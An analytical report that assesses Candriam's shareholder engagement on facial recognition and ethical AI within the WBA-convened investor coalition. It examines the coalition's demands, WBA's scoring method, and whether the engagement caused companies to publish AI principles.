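# What Candriam's investor engagement on AI and human rights achieved

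## What did Candriam and the coalition ask of companies, and how was progress measured?

Candriam is a European asset manager that invests for clients such as pension funds, insurers and private savers. According to Candriam (2022), it managed about EUR 143 billion in mid-2022 and is part of New York Life Investments, an arm of the American insurer New York Life. In 2021 Candriam began pressing companies about the human rights risks of facial recognition, software that detects, identifies or categorises people from images of their faces. In 2022 it joined a wider campaign on artificial intelligence (AI), the Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI ("the coalition"). The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA), a non-profit that scores large companies on social and environmental goals, convenes the coalition and collects the data on what companies publish about AI.

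Asset managers buy shares on their clients' behalf, and most shares carry votes. Stewardship is the use of voting and engagement to influence the companies an investor holds. Engagement is dialogue in which an investor asks a company to disclose or change something. The company generally has no legal duty to agree, or even to answer. If dialogue fails, investors can escalate by naming companies that do not respond, voting against directors, filing resolutions for the shareholders' meeting or selling their shares.

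### Why a shareholder might care

Part of the reason is that lawsuits, fines and lost customers reduce a company's value to its owners. *Facial Recognition and Human Rights* (Chekroun, Deleuze and Stevenart, 2021), the paper that opened Candriam's campaign in March 2021, cited Facebook's USD 650 million settlement under an Illinois privacy law over the use of people's photographs without their consent. It also noted that the US government had blacklisted several Chinese makers of surveillance systems for their part in the repression of the Uighurs.

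The paper also addressed harm to people. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for shoplifting after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. If cameras film 100,000 people a day, even software that is right 99.9% of the time will misidentify 100 of them. The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights call on businesses to respect human rights and correct abuses. Candriam's *Investor Engagement on Facial Recognition* (2021), the terms of reference for its campaign, applied that responsibility to investors as well.

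Several companies that declined to talk to coalition investors argued that the risks of AI were not material to their business, or did not apply to it at all. In corporate reporting, an issue is "material" if it matters enough for the company to report on it. The narrower definition covers only issues that affect the company's finances, while "double materiality" also covers the company's effects on people, the economy and the environment. In *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023), the World Benchmarking Alliance replied that media and communications firms, which most often argued that AI risks were not relevant to them, use AI for content recommendations, voice control and chatbots, and that some advertise this on their websites.

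### From facial recognition to a wider coalition

Candriam followed its paper with the *Investor Statement on Facial Recognition* (2021), which 52 investors and investor representatives with USD 4.8 trillion in assets had signed by June of that year. The signatories made four requests of companies involved in the technology:

- disclose its accuracy, as measured by a recognised scientific institution;
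- disclose the sources of their image databases, and show that they constantly monitor the software for bias by race, gender or age;
- show that they check clients properly before supplying them;
- show that victims have an effective way to complain and obtain a remedy.

Candriam planned two rounds of dialogue. In the first, from October 2021 to March 2022, investors would learn what each company did and identify good practice. In the second, from September 2022 to March 2023, they would press companies to adopt it. Afterwards, they would decide whether to escalate with any of them. Twenty-one investors, including Candriam, questioned 15 companies in the first round.

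The coalition grew out of a separate finding by the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA), whose Digital Inclusion Benchmark scores large technology companies on their public disclosures. In the 2021 edition, only 20 of 150 companies disclosed a commitment to ethical principles for AI. Investors responded with a joint statement in April 2022. In August WBA began writing to the other 130 companies, and seven replied immediately (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2022). WBA launched the coalition, first called the Collective Impact Coalition for Digital Inclusion, on 27 September. Two asset managers, Fidelity International and Boston Common Asset Management, led the investors, while non-governmental organisations and research groups formed a separate civil society arm.

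Candriam announced within a week that it had joined the coalition, but it ran its facial recognition work separately for more than a year. The two efforts merged when the coalition opened its second phase in February 2024. Benjamin Chekroun of Candriam said in the World Benchmarking Alliance's press release, *WBA, investors and civil society call on tech companies for more ambitious...* (2024), that responsible investors needed to unite behind one recognised initiative, and that the coalition had the resources, expertise and backing to press major technology companies. Merging also had a practical benefit, because companies that receive several similar requests can plead "engagement fatigue" and answer none of them.

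Candriam continued to coordinate the facial recognition work inside the coalition. It also joined Fidelity International and Boston Common on the steering committee, which assigns investors to companies and oversees the coalition's public communications. Amundi, Europe's largest asset manager, became the fourth investor on the committee in 2025.

WBA's figures for the coalition's size at its start differ a little. The launch announcement listed the two lead investors and 29 other financial institutions, with USD 6.3 trillion in assets. WBA later put the number at 33 investors in its 2023 progress report and at 32 in the next one, World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), with USD 6.9 trillion in both. By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors with USD 11.3 trillion, and 14 civil society groups. (The list of 64 includes the Church of England Pensions Board,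 with a note that it is a former member.)

These trillions are everything the members manage for their clients, including bonds and shares in companies that have nothing to do with technology, not just their stakes in the companies they approached. A manager with USD 100 billion might hold USD 1 billion of one company's shares, and only those shares give it votes there. Under the coalition's rules, the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI Investor Engagement Workstream Terms of Reference* (2024), an investor may not claim in a meeting that it represents the coalition's full assets. It may speak only for the money it manages, unless other investors have given written permission.

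### What the coalition asked for

In the first phase, from September 2022 to February 2024, the coalition mainly asked companies to publish AI principles, which are public statements of the ethical rules a company sets for developing or using AI. The German software company SAP, for example, has principles that follow UNESCO recommendations and emphasise human rights, non-discrimination, proportionality and the prevention of harm. SAP also prohibits certain "red line" uses, such as those that affect personal freedom.

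Investors took this demand to 44 companies that had no public AI principles. They asked each company how it defined AI in its business, how it included ethics in developing and using AI, who oversaw this work, and whether it was considering a public commitment. The demand was this basic because principles are easy to publish and give outsiders something to hold a company to. But because they are easy to publish, they are also weak evidence of change, and the World Benchmarking Alliance itself describes them as a "safe", high-level disclosure.

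The second phase kept the original demand and added three. In the World Benchmarking Alliance's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024), the signatories asked companies to put in place, and to disclose:

- AI principles covering the AI tools a company develops, uses or buys;
- strong governance, meaning clear responsibility for AI and oversight of it;
- implementation, meaning the particular tools and programmes that turn the principles into practice, down to the level of single products;
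- impact assessment, above all human rights impact assessments (HRIAs) of high-risk uses.

On governance, investors even asked whether an AI committee had the power to veto or change a product. As an example of implementation, Spark New Zealand, a telecoms operator, requires employees in its generative AI pilots to complete training and review the company's AI principles before they get access to the tools.

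An HRIA is a structured study of how a product or activity affects people's rights, who is affected and what should be done. Microsoft commissioned one after some shareholders raised concerns that government agencies were using its products to abuse human rights, particularly those of Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. It hired human rights specialists at the law firm Foley Hoag, and the published version sets out the scope, method, detailed findings and recommendations. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* lists what the organisation wants to see from such a study: the scope, the groups affected, the AI functions covered and the results. An HRIA therefore requires much more of a company than AI principles do, because somebody has to investigate a real product and the company has to publish findings that may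 embarrass it.

The investors said in 2024 that they would extend their efforts to all 200 companies in the benchmark, but the list of targeted companies, those that coalition investors tried to engage whether or not they answered, grew from 44 to 81. WBA's table of outcomes covers 76 companies. A team of no more than five to seven investors handles each company. The team's lead investor drafts a plan, approaches the company (usually through its investor relations department), keeps minutes and reports back to the steering committee. The team's first milestone is a meeting with the company. WBA supplies data but does not normally attend meetings.

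*A human centred architecture for AI*, by coalition member Storebrand Asset Management, says collective engagement is often the most productive kind because the issues are so broad and the companies so large. This arrangement makes the results harder to judge, because investors are not allowed to publicly attribute statements made in the meetings. Outsiders have to rely on participants' summaries and on what companies publish.

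### How WBA scores a company

The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) measures progress with its Digital Inclusion Benchmark, which covered 100 companies in 2020, 150 in 2021 and 200 from 2023. WBA's *Methodology for the 2026 Digital Inclusion Benchmark* (2024) describes the procedure. An outside research firm searches annual reports, policy documents and company websites for evidence on a list of yes-or-no points, which WBA calls elements. WBA staff check the answers and send them to the company, which can offer corrections or point to other public documents. A company scores zero on any element for which there is no public evidence. WBA treats these gaps as a lack of transparency because, it says, some companies already publish information on each element.

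An indicator is a set of elements on one subject. In 2023 WBA tried out an indicator on AI, with eight elements worth 0.25 points each, for a maximum score of 2. The table applies it to an imaginary telephone company that has published a page of AI principles and done little else.

| Element in the 2023 trial | The imaginary company | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI principles that apply to the whole group | Yes, they cover all its subsidiaries | 0.25 |
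| A clear commitment to the principles | No, it calls them "topics for reflection" | 0 |
| Principles that are the company's own | Yes, its staff wrote them | 0.25 |
| Principles in a standalone document | Yes, they have their own web page | 0.25 |
| Respect for human rights in the principles | Yes, one paragraph covers it | 0.25 |
| A committee that oversees ethical AI | No | 0 |
| A description of how the principles work in practice | No | 0 |
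| HRIAs focused on AI | No | 0 |
| Total | | 1.00 out of 2 |

The company earns half the available points with a single web page. Four of the eight elements concern the existence and form of the principles, and a fifth concerns their wording. Equal weighting also has odd results. If the company had published its principles only in an annual report, moving them to their own page would have gained it 0.25 points, as much as conducting an HRIA.

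The current indicator, which WBA first used for the results it published in early 2026, has five elements and runs from 0 to 1. Wikirate's *DIB-D.02*, an entry in an open database of company data, confirms that each element counts for 20%. The elements are group-level AI principles, a commitment to follow regional or international AI frameworks, respect for human rights in the principles, HRIAs, and disclosure of how the company governs AI. The imaginary company meets the first and third, so it scores 0.4, or 40%, compared with 50% in the trial, even though its disclosures are the same. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, and the number of companies that meet a given element is a better guide to change over time. Implementation, one of the coalition's four demands, no longer has its own element.

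In the company-by-company table that WBA published in September 2023, most of the answers seem to be one column to the right of their proper headings. The HRIA column contains eight yeses, but according to the accompanying text, six companies have HRIAs and eight explain how they put their principles into practice. The "AI ethics committee?" column contains 31 yeses, which is the text's figure for principles that mention human rights. The totals in the text are probably right, but a reader who looks up a single company in the table may get the wrong answer.

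The method's main limitation is that it measures disclosure rather than conduct. The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) designed the benchmark to look at performance as well as policy, and the wording "carries out HRIAs" (human rights impact assessments) describes an action, but WBA gives credit only for what it can find in public documents. A company that published good principles and ignored them would score as well as one that followed them. Companies can also miss credit for responsible practices. In 2023, WBA praised Spotify for publishing research on responsible AI and sharing lessons from an assessment of its algorithms, but Spotify failed the first element because it kept its internal AI guidelines private and had no consolidated set of public principles. Nintendo has no standalone AI policy, but it publicly avoids building new generative AI tools into its game design, and the indicator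 has no element for that form of caution.

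## What do Candriam's own reports say it achieved?

WBA's benchmark covers only what companies publish, so investors' own reports are the main source on what happened in the meetings. The most detailed is Candriam's *Investor Engagement on Human Rights Risks of Facial Recognition Technology* (2022), an interim report on the facial recognition campaign. Later information about Candriam's AI work comes mostly from its annual engagement reports.

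### The facial recognition dialogues

Candriam sent the investor statement to about 60 companies in June 2021 and invited 15 of them to talks at the end of that year. The conversations ran from December 2021 to May 2022. Nine of the 15 companies made software and three made semiconductors. The others were an internet platform, an online retailer and a telecoms company. In a typical meeting, three or more investors met the company officers responsible for ethics, sustainability, law or technology.

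Candriam chose the companies mainly for their importance in the facial recognition market, and did not consider whether the participating investors owned shares in them. Thirteen were listed and two were private. Asset managers like these investors seldom have votes at private companies, and they may have held few shares in some of the listed ones, so the first round was closer to a survey than to a pressure campaign.

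Some of the 15 companies replied to Candriam only by email and others did not reply at all, but Candriam does not say how many were in each group. It found the weakest practices among these two groups, although investors also have less chance of finding good practices at a company that does not reply.

Every company that Candriam spoke to or analysed had a human rights policy. Very few of the policies mentioned the risks of AI, and none mentioned facial recognition. But Candriam said in its press release on the findings that four of the 15 companies covered facial recognition in their policies. Four may be the number of policies that mentioned AI, but Candriam does not explain the difference.

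Companies came closest to meeting the 2021 investor statement's requests on accuracy. Most had submitted their algorithms for independent public testing, mainly by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. Every company that answered the question about image sources told the investors that its databases were, in Candriam's words, "free of consent". This could mean that the people pictured never agreed, or that the images did not require their agreement. Few companies had considered how clients might misuse their products. On remedies for victims, Candriam wrote that its expectations on grievance mechanisms "remain untouched".

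The chip makers showed little interest in what happened to their products after the sale, even though they designed chips specifically for facial recognition. Some thought their responsibility ended once they had sold to authorised customers in authorised countries. They had few ethics policies or human rights impact assessments. Candriam tentatively suggested that companies become more aware of the risks the closer they are to the algorithm, which would also explain why software companies did best. But the sample included only three chip makers.

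Candriam turned the better answers into recommendations, some stricter than the original requests. It wanted companies to stop selling facial recognition to police forces until strong regulation was in place, and to restrict software that sorts faces by traits such as gender, race or emotion. It also wanted a person to confirm any result with serious consequences. One maker of passport gates already required one officer to supervise every five gates.

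### Microsoft, Motorola Solutions and Thales

Candriam held up three companies as examples to the rest, including Microsoft and Motorola Solutions. Microsoft had released six principles for facial recognition in 2018, including fairness, consent and lawful surveillance. It also assessed the possible harms of its AI systems with a template it made public. Motorola Solutions, which sells video security systems, designed its software to advise people rather than take consequential action by itself. A user could ask a second person to verify a match.

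Thales supplies passport gates to Charles de Gaulle airport in Paris. Its software compares the traveller's face with the encrypted data in the passport, so it does not need to search a database of other people. The system destroys the data once the traveller has left, and children under 15 may not use it.

The investors observed these practices but did not bring them about. Microsoft's principles were three years old when the campaign began, and Candriam does not credit the dialogue with any of the features at Motorola Solutions or Thales.

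Candriam also lists major developments since the investor statement, including two apparent successes for which it does not claim credit. In November 2021 Facebook shut down its facial recognition feature and deleted a billion "face prints", the digital templates it used to recognise people. In June 2022 Microsoft withdrew tools meant to infer people's emotions, gender or age from their faces. Candriam noted that Facebook's announcement matched the goals of the investor statement.

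Facebook acted a month before the dialogues started, and after its USD 650 million privacy settlement. Microsoft's decision came just after the dialogues ended, and the investors had spoken to a key officer in its ethics process, so they may have influenced it slightly. But Microsoft had been refining its standards for years. The same list includes China's regulation of algorithms and Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify Russian soldiers, neither of which can reasonably be attributed to the investors.

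Candriam intended the second round to change what companies did, and promised to report the results in 2023. Chekroun and colleagues repeated the promise on Candriam's website. Candriam does not appear to have published a report on that round. Its *2024 Annual Engagement and Voting Report* (2025) briefly reviews the campaign but links only to the 2021 paper and the 2022 interim report.

In that review, Candriam said the campaign covered 30 companies between 2021 and 2023, twice the number in the interim report. The other 15 may have been added in the second round, but Candriam does not identify them. It describes no change at any of the 30 companies. The results it mentions are a better understanding of the companies' difficulties, a report on best practices and a recognition that regulation was needed.

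### AI in the annual reports

AI is a small part of Candriam's stewardship. Candriam's *2022 Engagement Annual Review* (2023) reports direct contact with 336 companies in 2022, and its *2023 Annual Engagement & Voting Report* (2024) reports direct contact with 314 in 2023, across all environmental, social and governance (ESG) subjects. The *2025 Annual Engagement and Voting Report* (2026) reports that Candriam contacted 237 companies directly in 2025 and targeted 598 through joint initiatives. Candriam's dedicated stewardship team had five people.

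In its report for 2024, Candriam wrote that "we" had met 24 large technology companies, including internet platforms, telecoms companies and chip designers. It did not make clear whether "we" meant Candriam or the whole coalition. Candriam reported two examples of good practice from the meetings: red teaming, in which experts attack an AI system before release to find its weaknesses, and watermarking, which embeds a hidden signal in text or images so that others can identify them as AI-generated. It did not say which companies did these things, or whether any of them started after talking to investors.

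Candriam's most distinctive role was leading the coalition's group on telecoms operators, to give other investors practical insights for their own conversations. It also helped run webinars with AI experts and, outside the coalition, talked to companies in its own portfolios about AI. Much of this work was for the benefit of other investors. Candriam does not report which operators the telecoms group met, what the investors asked of each or what any operator did afterwards.

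The AI sections for 2024 and 2025 contain no company case, even an anonymous one. Candriam names only Microsoft in them, in connection with a shareholder vote. The coalition's rules stop investors from publicly attributing what companies say in meetings, but Candriam could still describe a case anonymously, as it does for other subjects.

In 2025, for example, Candriam helped organise a workshop for the perfume industry on child labour in jasmine picking, and the organisers then sent letters to the companies' management. One European fragrance supplier acknowledged that the workshop and the letter had contributed to its decision to improve its checks for human rights risks. This is Candriam's account of what the supplier said, but it is fairly good evidence of influence because the supplier itself made the connection.

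Candriam also describes its dealings with a European carmaker that faced allegations of Uyghur forced labour. The talks began in 2022, and for years Candriam could reach only the investor relations department. Candriam lowered the carmaker's ESG score and removed it from the funds that it classifies as most sustainable under EU rules. In 2025 it delivered a letter from ten investors, met the chief executive at a conference and finally got a meeting with the human rights officer. The carmaker has since improved its screening of high-risk suppliers. Candriam does not prove that it caused the improvement, but it does report what the investors did and what the carmaker did next.

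Candriam openly reports that many companies still do not respond to the coalition, that few apply their AI principles systematically, and that WBA's latest figures show progress slowing. It concludes that these results "reinforce the case for sustained engagement". A year earlier, it had presented rising numbers under the heading "Progress in sight" and also planned to continue engaging. If Candriam treats both good and bad results as reasons for more engagement, it cannot use either to test whether engagement works.

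### Calls with 52 companies, or meetings with 31?

Candriam says that by March 2026 the coalition was seeking engagement with 76 companies and had "held calls with 52 since 2022", or 68% of them. But according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's progress report of December 2025, 52 companies responded in some way and only 31 (41%) agreed to meet.

Candriam probably mistook WBA's count of 52 responses for a count of calls. A response can be an email that declines a meeting. Investors could have held calls with another 21 companies in the three months between the two reports, but it would be quite a coincidence if that brought the total to exactly 52. WBA's figures are safer to use because they count responses and meetings separately.

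Candriam's general statistics require similar caution. Candriam openly states that it counts any attempt to contact a company on an ESG subject as a "dialogue", whether or not the company answers. Its total of 766 collaborative dialogues for 2025 may therefore include attempts that received no reply.

### The two awards

The coalition won two awards in 2025. One was the "Recognition for Action: Human Rights" award from the Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), a UN-supported investor network that Candriam joined as a founding signatory in 2006. The other was an award for excellence in stewardship from the International Corporate Governance Network (ICGN), an investor-led association.

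Candriam does not give the juries' reasons, but it lists what the coalition has done since 2022. The coalition connected investors with civil society organisations, encouraged companies to disclose their AI principles and governance, promoted oversight and risk management, and drew attention to human rights in the debate on AI. The only numbers on the list are for the coalition's membership, and the list includes no changes at companies.

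Candriam regards outside assessments such as these awards as independent feedback on the quality, consistency and effectiveness of its work. The awards suggest that others in the investment industry thought well of the coalition, but without the juries' reasons, they are weak evidence that it changed how companies handle AI.

### How Candriam grades its dialogues

At the start of each dialogue, Candriam sets a primary objective, which is to get the company to disclose more, to influence what the company does, or to inform Candriam's own investment decisions. When the dialogue closes, Candriam grades the objective as fully achieved (met during the year), partially achieved (tangible progress towards it) or not achieved. It also records whether the dialogue changed its analyst's opinion of the company.

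Candriam grades an engagement objective on whether the change happened, whatever the cause. If an investor asks a company in January to publish AI principles, and the company publishes them in October because a large customer insisted, the objective is fully achieved under Candriam's definitions. Candriam assigns the grade when the dialogue closes, so it can also miss a success if the company acts later.

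In 2025, the main purpose of 60% of Candriam's individual dialogues was to inform its own decisions, which does not require the companies it spoke to to change anything. Another 33% aimed to influence corporate practice, compared with 83% of collaborative dialogues.

Joint dialogues have rarely changed the analysts' opinions. Candriam's *2024 Annual Engagement Report* (2025) records 151 collaborative dialogues that closed that year, not counting two very large surveys. The dialogue reinforced the analyst's existing opinion in 99% of cases and improved it in 1%. Candriam argues that such results do not imply a limited impact, because it chooses subjects that its analysts have already studied and the talks usually confirm what they know. That is a fair description of how analysts work, but if many companies had improved a great deal after talking to investors, more of those opinions would probably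 have risen.

Candriam admits that assessing the impact of engagement "remains challenging", because the subjects are so diverse and companies take time to change. It does not mention that lawmakers, customers, campaigners and competitors may be pushing the same companies in the same direction, which makes Candriam's own effect even harder to assess.

Candriam publishes its engagement results for all subjects together, with no separate grade for AI, so an outsider cannot separate the results of the AI dialogues from those on climate change or forced labour. Its list of joint initiatives includes the coalition, but gives only the year Candriam joined, the type of initiative, its theme, what prompted it and Candriam's role, described as a "mix of roles". In joint initiatives, Candriam may lead the talks with one company, actively support another investor's talks with a second, and only lend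 its name to talks with a third.

Across all subjects in 2025, Candriam co-led 41 dialogues, took an active part in 62 and passively supported 761, a figure that includes investor statements. It does not say how many of the 41 concerned AI. It probably knows, because since 2022 it has kept a database that it says tracks the objectives, milestones and level of achievement of every engagement.

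## How many companies published AI principles, and did the coalition cause it?

By January 2026, 77 of the 200 companies in the benchmark had published AI principles, up from 44 in early 2023. The coalition's main claim is that 19 of the 44 companies it first targeted published their first principles during the campaign. WBA's own tables support a figure closer to 11. They also suggest that targeted companies published principles more often than others, but the way investors chose their targets may explain the difference.

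Because the benchmark has grown, the totals for different years do not all describe the same sample.

| Date | First 100 companies | 150 companies | 200 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 benchmark | 14 | | |
| 2021 benchmark | 15 | 20 | |
| Coalition's launch, September 2022 | | 33 | |
| Early 2023 | 30 | | 44 |
| September 2023 | | 47 | 52 |
| September 2024 | | | 71 |
| January 2026 | | | 77 |

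Among the 100 companies in the benchmark's first edition, the number with published AI principles roughly doubled. Slides on the 2023 benchmark on the website of the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, compare 14 companies in the first edition with 44 "today", but the first figure is out of 100 companies and the second is out of 200.

The World Benchmarking Alliance's figures for the first 100 companies also vary slightly. The December 2025 progress report gives the increase between the 2021 benchmark and early 2023 as 15, *Stakeholders can influence company behaviour* gives it as 14, and *See all results of the 2023 Digital Inclusion Benchmark* (2023) gives it as 13.

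The two early figures for the 150 companies matter more. The investors' joint statement of April 2022, the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA)'s *Investor Statement on Ethical AI*, put the number with AI principles at 20. WBA later used 33, which it sometimes dated to the 2021 benchmark and sometimes to the coalition's launch in 2022.

The count of 33 more likely dates from the coalition's launch. The World Benchmarking Alliance's (WBA's) 2023 progress report lists all 52 companies that had principles by that September, with the year each adopted them. Of the 47 that were in the older sample of 150, 21 had principles by the end of 2020 and 31 by the end of 2021. A count of 20 therefore fits the beginning of 2021, and a count of 33 fits 2022. WBA may also have used a stricter test for the 20, since it described them as companies that disclosed a commitment to their principles. If the count of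 33 does date from the launch, about 13 of the 150 companies published principles after WBA's research for the 2021 benchmark but before the coalition began.

### Slower growth since 2024

The World Benchmarking Alliance found that only nine companies published AI principles for the first time in 2025, compared with 19 in 2024. It released these latest figures the week before the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos, according to Sustainable Investor's *Global Benchmark Highlights AI’s Human Rights Blind Spot*.

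Adoption slowed even among the companies that still had no principles. In the year to September 2024, 19 of 148 such companies (13%) published some. In 2025, nine of the remaining 129 or so (7%) did. The smaller pool of companies therefore explains little of the fall in new adopters. The World Benchmarking Alliance (2026) has since compared the 77 companies with principles to the 52 in 2023, which is accurate but hides the slowdown because it leaves out the 2024 figure of 71.

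Adding nine new companies to 71 gives 80, not 77, and WBA does not explain the difference. Most likely, the counting rules changed. According to Wikirate's *About the data*, the 2026 count includes only principles that a company developed itself, and excludes those in an annual or sustainability report. World Benchmarking Alliance's *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024) shows that five of the 71 companies had only endorsed principles written by others.

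Without those five, the 2024 figure would be 66, and the nine new companies would bring it to 75. The other two may have published in late 2024. WBA's "19 in 2024" is the increase from September 2023 to September 2024, and WBA expected "at least a few more" companies to publish by the end of the year. This explanation is only a guess, and the list of 200 companies may also have changed. World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark 2026 Methodology* (2024) lists consistency between editions as an aim, but its summary of changes does not mention the stricter rule. If the rule did remove some companies, the true increase since 2024 is slightly larger than six.

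### Did 19 of the 44 targeted companies publish principles?

In December 2025, the World Benchmarking Alliance wrote that 19 of the 44 companies targeted in the first phase, or 43%, had published their first AI principles during the engagement. The page on the coalition's 2025 PRI award repeats the figure but does not independently confirm it, because a guest contributor wrote the page and PRI does not necessarily endorse its contents.

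The number 19 first appeared in the 2023 progress report, as the difference between the 52 companies with principles in September 2023 and the earlier 33. But the sample had also grown, from 150 companies to 200. In the same report, WBA split the 19 into 14 companies from the older sample and five it had just added to the benchmark: Capgemini, HPE, Juniper Networks, NXP and Panasonic.

WBA also wrote that coalition members had led outreach to all 19 companies, and that the 44 targets came from the older sample of 150. These statements cannot both be true, because the five added companies were not in that sample. By WBA's own split, the coalition could claim at most 14 of the 44, or 32%. Four of the five added companies had principles dated 2021, before the coalition existed.

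The dates suggest an even lower number. Only 17 of the 52 companies have principles dated 2022 or 2023. An annex to the December 2025 report lists the companies that investors had approached since 2022, and only 11 of the 17 are on it.

| Did investors approach the company, according to the 2025 annex? | Companies with principles dated 2022 or 2023 |
|---|---|
| Yes, and it answered | Alibaba, Baidu, Infineon, KPN, Nokia, Palantir, Spark New Zealand, Verizon |
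| Yes, but it did not answer | eBay, SoftBank, Twilio |
| Not listed | Cisco, Dell, Naspers, Panasonic, Xiaomi, Yandex |

The two versions of WBA's 2023 report differ in page layout but list the same companies, dates and totals. WBA was generous with some entries. For eBay, it counted a code of conduct for third parties, such as suppliers.

Several things could explain the gap between 11 and 19:

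- The annex may be incomplete. WBA says investors targeted 81 companies, but the annex names 77 (and the text says 76). Even if the missing four were all new adopters, the total would be only 15.
- WBA may have counted some companies with principles dated 2021. Six more companies in the annex fit that description: Capgemini, Intel, Meta, Nvidia, SK Telecom and Tencent. Including them would bring the total to 17, but they adopted their principles before the investors' first joint statement.
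- Some targets may have published after September 2023. WBA says the first phase lasted until February 2024, although the PRI page says it ended in September 2023. It would be quite a coincidence if a new count had also come to exactly 19.

The simplest explanation is that WBA took the increase for the whole benchmark and later attributed it to the 44 targets. The published evidence supports a figure of about 11 of the 44, or 25%. Even that figure assumes that all 11 were among the original targets, and neither progress report names those targets. Investors may have approached some of the 11 only in the second phase, after those companies had already published principles.

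### Did targeted companies publish principles more often than others?

A success rate of 25% is little evidence of the coalition's effect unless we know how many companies would have published principles anyway. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance (2024), all 44 targets lacked public principles, so some of the new adopters would have been among them even if the investors had done nothing.

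By WBA's dates, 119 of the 150 companies in the older sample had no principles at the end of 2021, and 16 of those had published some by September 2023. The 44 targets made up 37% of the 119, so if targeting had no effect, roughly six of the 16 new adopters would still have been targets.

If all 11 companies in the annex were original targets, then 25% of targets published AI principles, a clearly higher rate than the 7% among other companies (five of 75). But if only six of the 11 were original targets, the two groups published principles at about the same rate.

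The 2025 figures allow a better check, because by then WBA had named the companies that investors approached. Six of that year's nine new adopters are in the annex: Analog Devices, HCL, Logitech, MTN, ServiceNow and Tele2. The other three are Digital Realty Trust, e& and Kyocera. When the year began, at most 47 companies in the annex lacked principles, as did about 80 others in the benchmark. So at least 13% of the approached companies without principles published them in 2025, compared with about 4% of the others without them.

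This supports WBA's statement that engagement and new principles are correlated, although nine companies are too few for a firm conclusion. It does not show that engagement caused the difference. Two of the six, Analog Devices and MTN, never answered the investors. A letter can have an effect without a reply, but these companies may have acted for other reasons.

Investors also chose companies from their own portfolios rather than at random. These companies may be better known than the rest of the benchmark or face more pressure from customers and lawmakers, so they might publish principles sooner whether or not investors contact them.

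### The case for and against the coalition's influence

The most direct evidence is that some companies, according to WBA, said privately that investor pressure through the coalition had "sparked or accelerated" their decision to publish. This deserves some weight, because a company knows its own reasons better than outsiders do. But WBA does not say how many companies said so or which ones, and companies have a reason to flatter their shareholders. "Sparked or accelerated" also groups companies that published because of the coalition with those that would have published anyway, perhaps three months later.

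Cisco, SoftBank and Spark New Zealand took part in the coalition's launch in September 2022 and published their principles afterwards. WBA dates all three sets to 2022, so the companies finished them within about three months. They may well have been working on the principles before the launch, which would also explain why they were willing to appear at it. The annex lists only one of the three, Spark New Zealand, as having answered investors.

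WBA's other main argument is about timing. Among the first 100 companies, only Adobe published principles between the 2020 and 2021 benchmarks. WBA says it formed the coalition in early 2022 in response to this slow progress, and by early 2023 another 15 of the 100 had principles.

But the dates in WBA's table make the change look less sudden. Of the 52 companies, 14 adopted their principles in 2021, more than in any other year. Another 12 did so in 2022 and five in the first eight months of 2023. Many of the 2021 principles probably came too late for that year's benchmark, so they added to the jump in the next count even though the coalition cannot have caused them.

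Other events also pushed companies to publish AI principles. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, which regulates AI according to its risks, in April 2021, and the European Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the coalition's launch, and dozens of technology companies rushed to add generative AI to their products. China issued rules for generative AI in 2023.

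ChatGPT came out a month before the end of 2022, so it cannot explain most of the principles dated that year. It is a more plausible cause of the 19 new sets of principles in the year to September 2024. WBA itself treats regulation as an important influence, and warned in December 2025 that progress could stop abruptly as the United States and the EU relaxed their rules. If weaker regulation can slow the spread of AI principles, the prospect of stricter regulation probably encouraged it earlier.

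The slowdown in 2025 is also evidence against a large effect. The number of new adopters fell by half, even though the coalition had about twice as many investors and nearly twice as many target companies as at its launch. But the remaining companies may have been harder to persuade. ASML, SK Hynix, TSMC and Uber answered the investors but still had no public AI principles in January 2026.

The coalition probably led a few companies to publish principles, or to publish them sooner, but it is unlikely to have caused most of the increase. The annex lists only eight of the 17 companies with principles dated 2022 or 2023 as having answered investors. Unless the annex is badly incomplete, dialogue with investors can explain at most eight cases, and some of those companies probably would have published principles anyway.

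### What research on shareholder engagement has found

*Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) examined 2,152 engagements by one large asset manager with 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. The engagements concerned environmental, social and governance issues, and 18% succeeded. Success was more likely when a company had a reputation to protect and the means to make the change. On environmental and social issues, it also helped if investors worked together.

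The coalition's 25% looks good next to that, but publishing a page of principles is easier than many of the changes in the study, so the two figures are not really comparable. Much like Candriam, the study counted a success when the company did what the investor wanted, whether or not the investor was the reason.

*Coordinated Engagements* (2021), by the same three researchers, studied joint campaigns organised through PRI's investor network. It found that having one investor lead the dialogue while others supported it worked well, particularly if the lead investor came from the same country as the company. The coalition works in a similar way. The study also found that investors were more likely to lead when they had a larger stake in the company, so the engagements with the most committed leaders also differ from the others in ways that could affect the result.

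Heath, Macciocchi, Michaely and colleagues (2023) looked more directly at selection in *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* and found that socially responsible funds chose companies that already polluted less and treated their employees better. To separate choice from influence, they studied what happened when money moved into these funds for reasons unrelated to the companies' conduct, and found that the companies did not change their behaviour significantly. The study shows how investors can appear to improve companies when they have mainly picked good ones. It does not show that engagement fails, because it examined share ownership rather than organised dialogue.

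### A comparison that would settle the question

WBA probably already has the information needed for a much better test of the coalition's effect. It would need to publish the names of the 44 original targets, the date investors first contacted each one, and the month each company in the benchmark published its principles. Researchers could then match each target with companies of similar size in the same industry and region that had no principles on that date and that investors had not approached. If a clearly larger share of the targets than of the matched companies published principles within, say, 18 months of first contact, the case that the coalition caused them to do so would be much stronger.

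Matching cannot remove every difference between companies, because investors may have picked those that seemed ready to act. In 2022 the coalition approached 44 of the more than 100 candidate companies that had no AI principles. Choosing the 44 at random would have solved that problem, with the others as a comparison group. The coalition could then have approached some of the others in the second phase.

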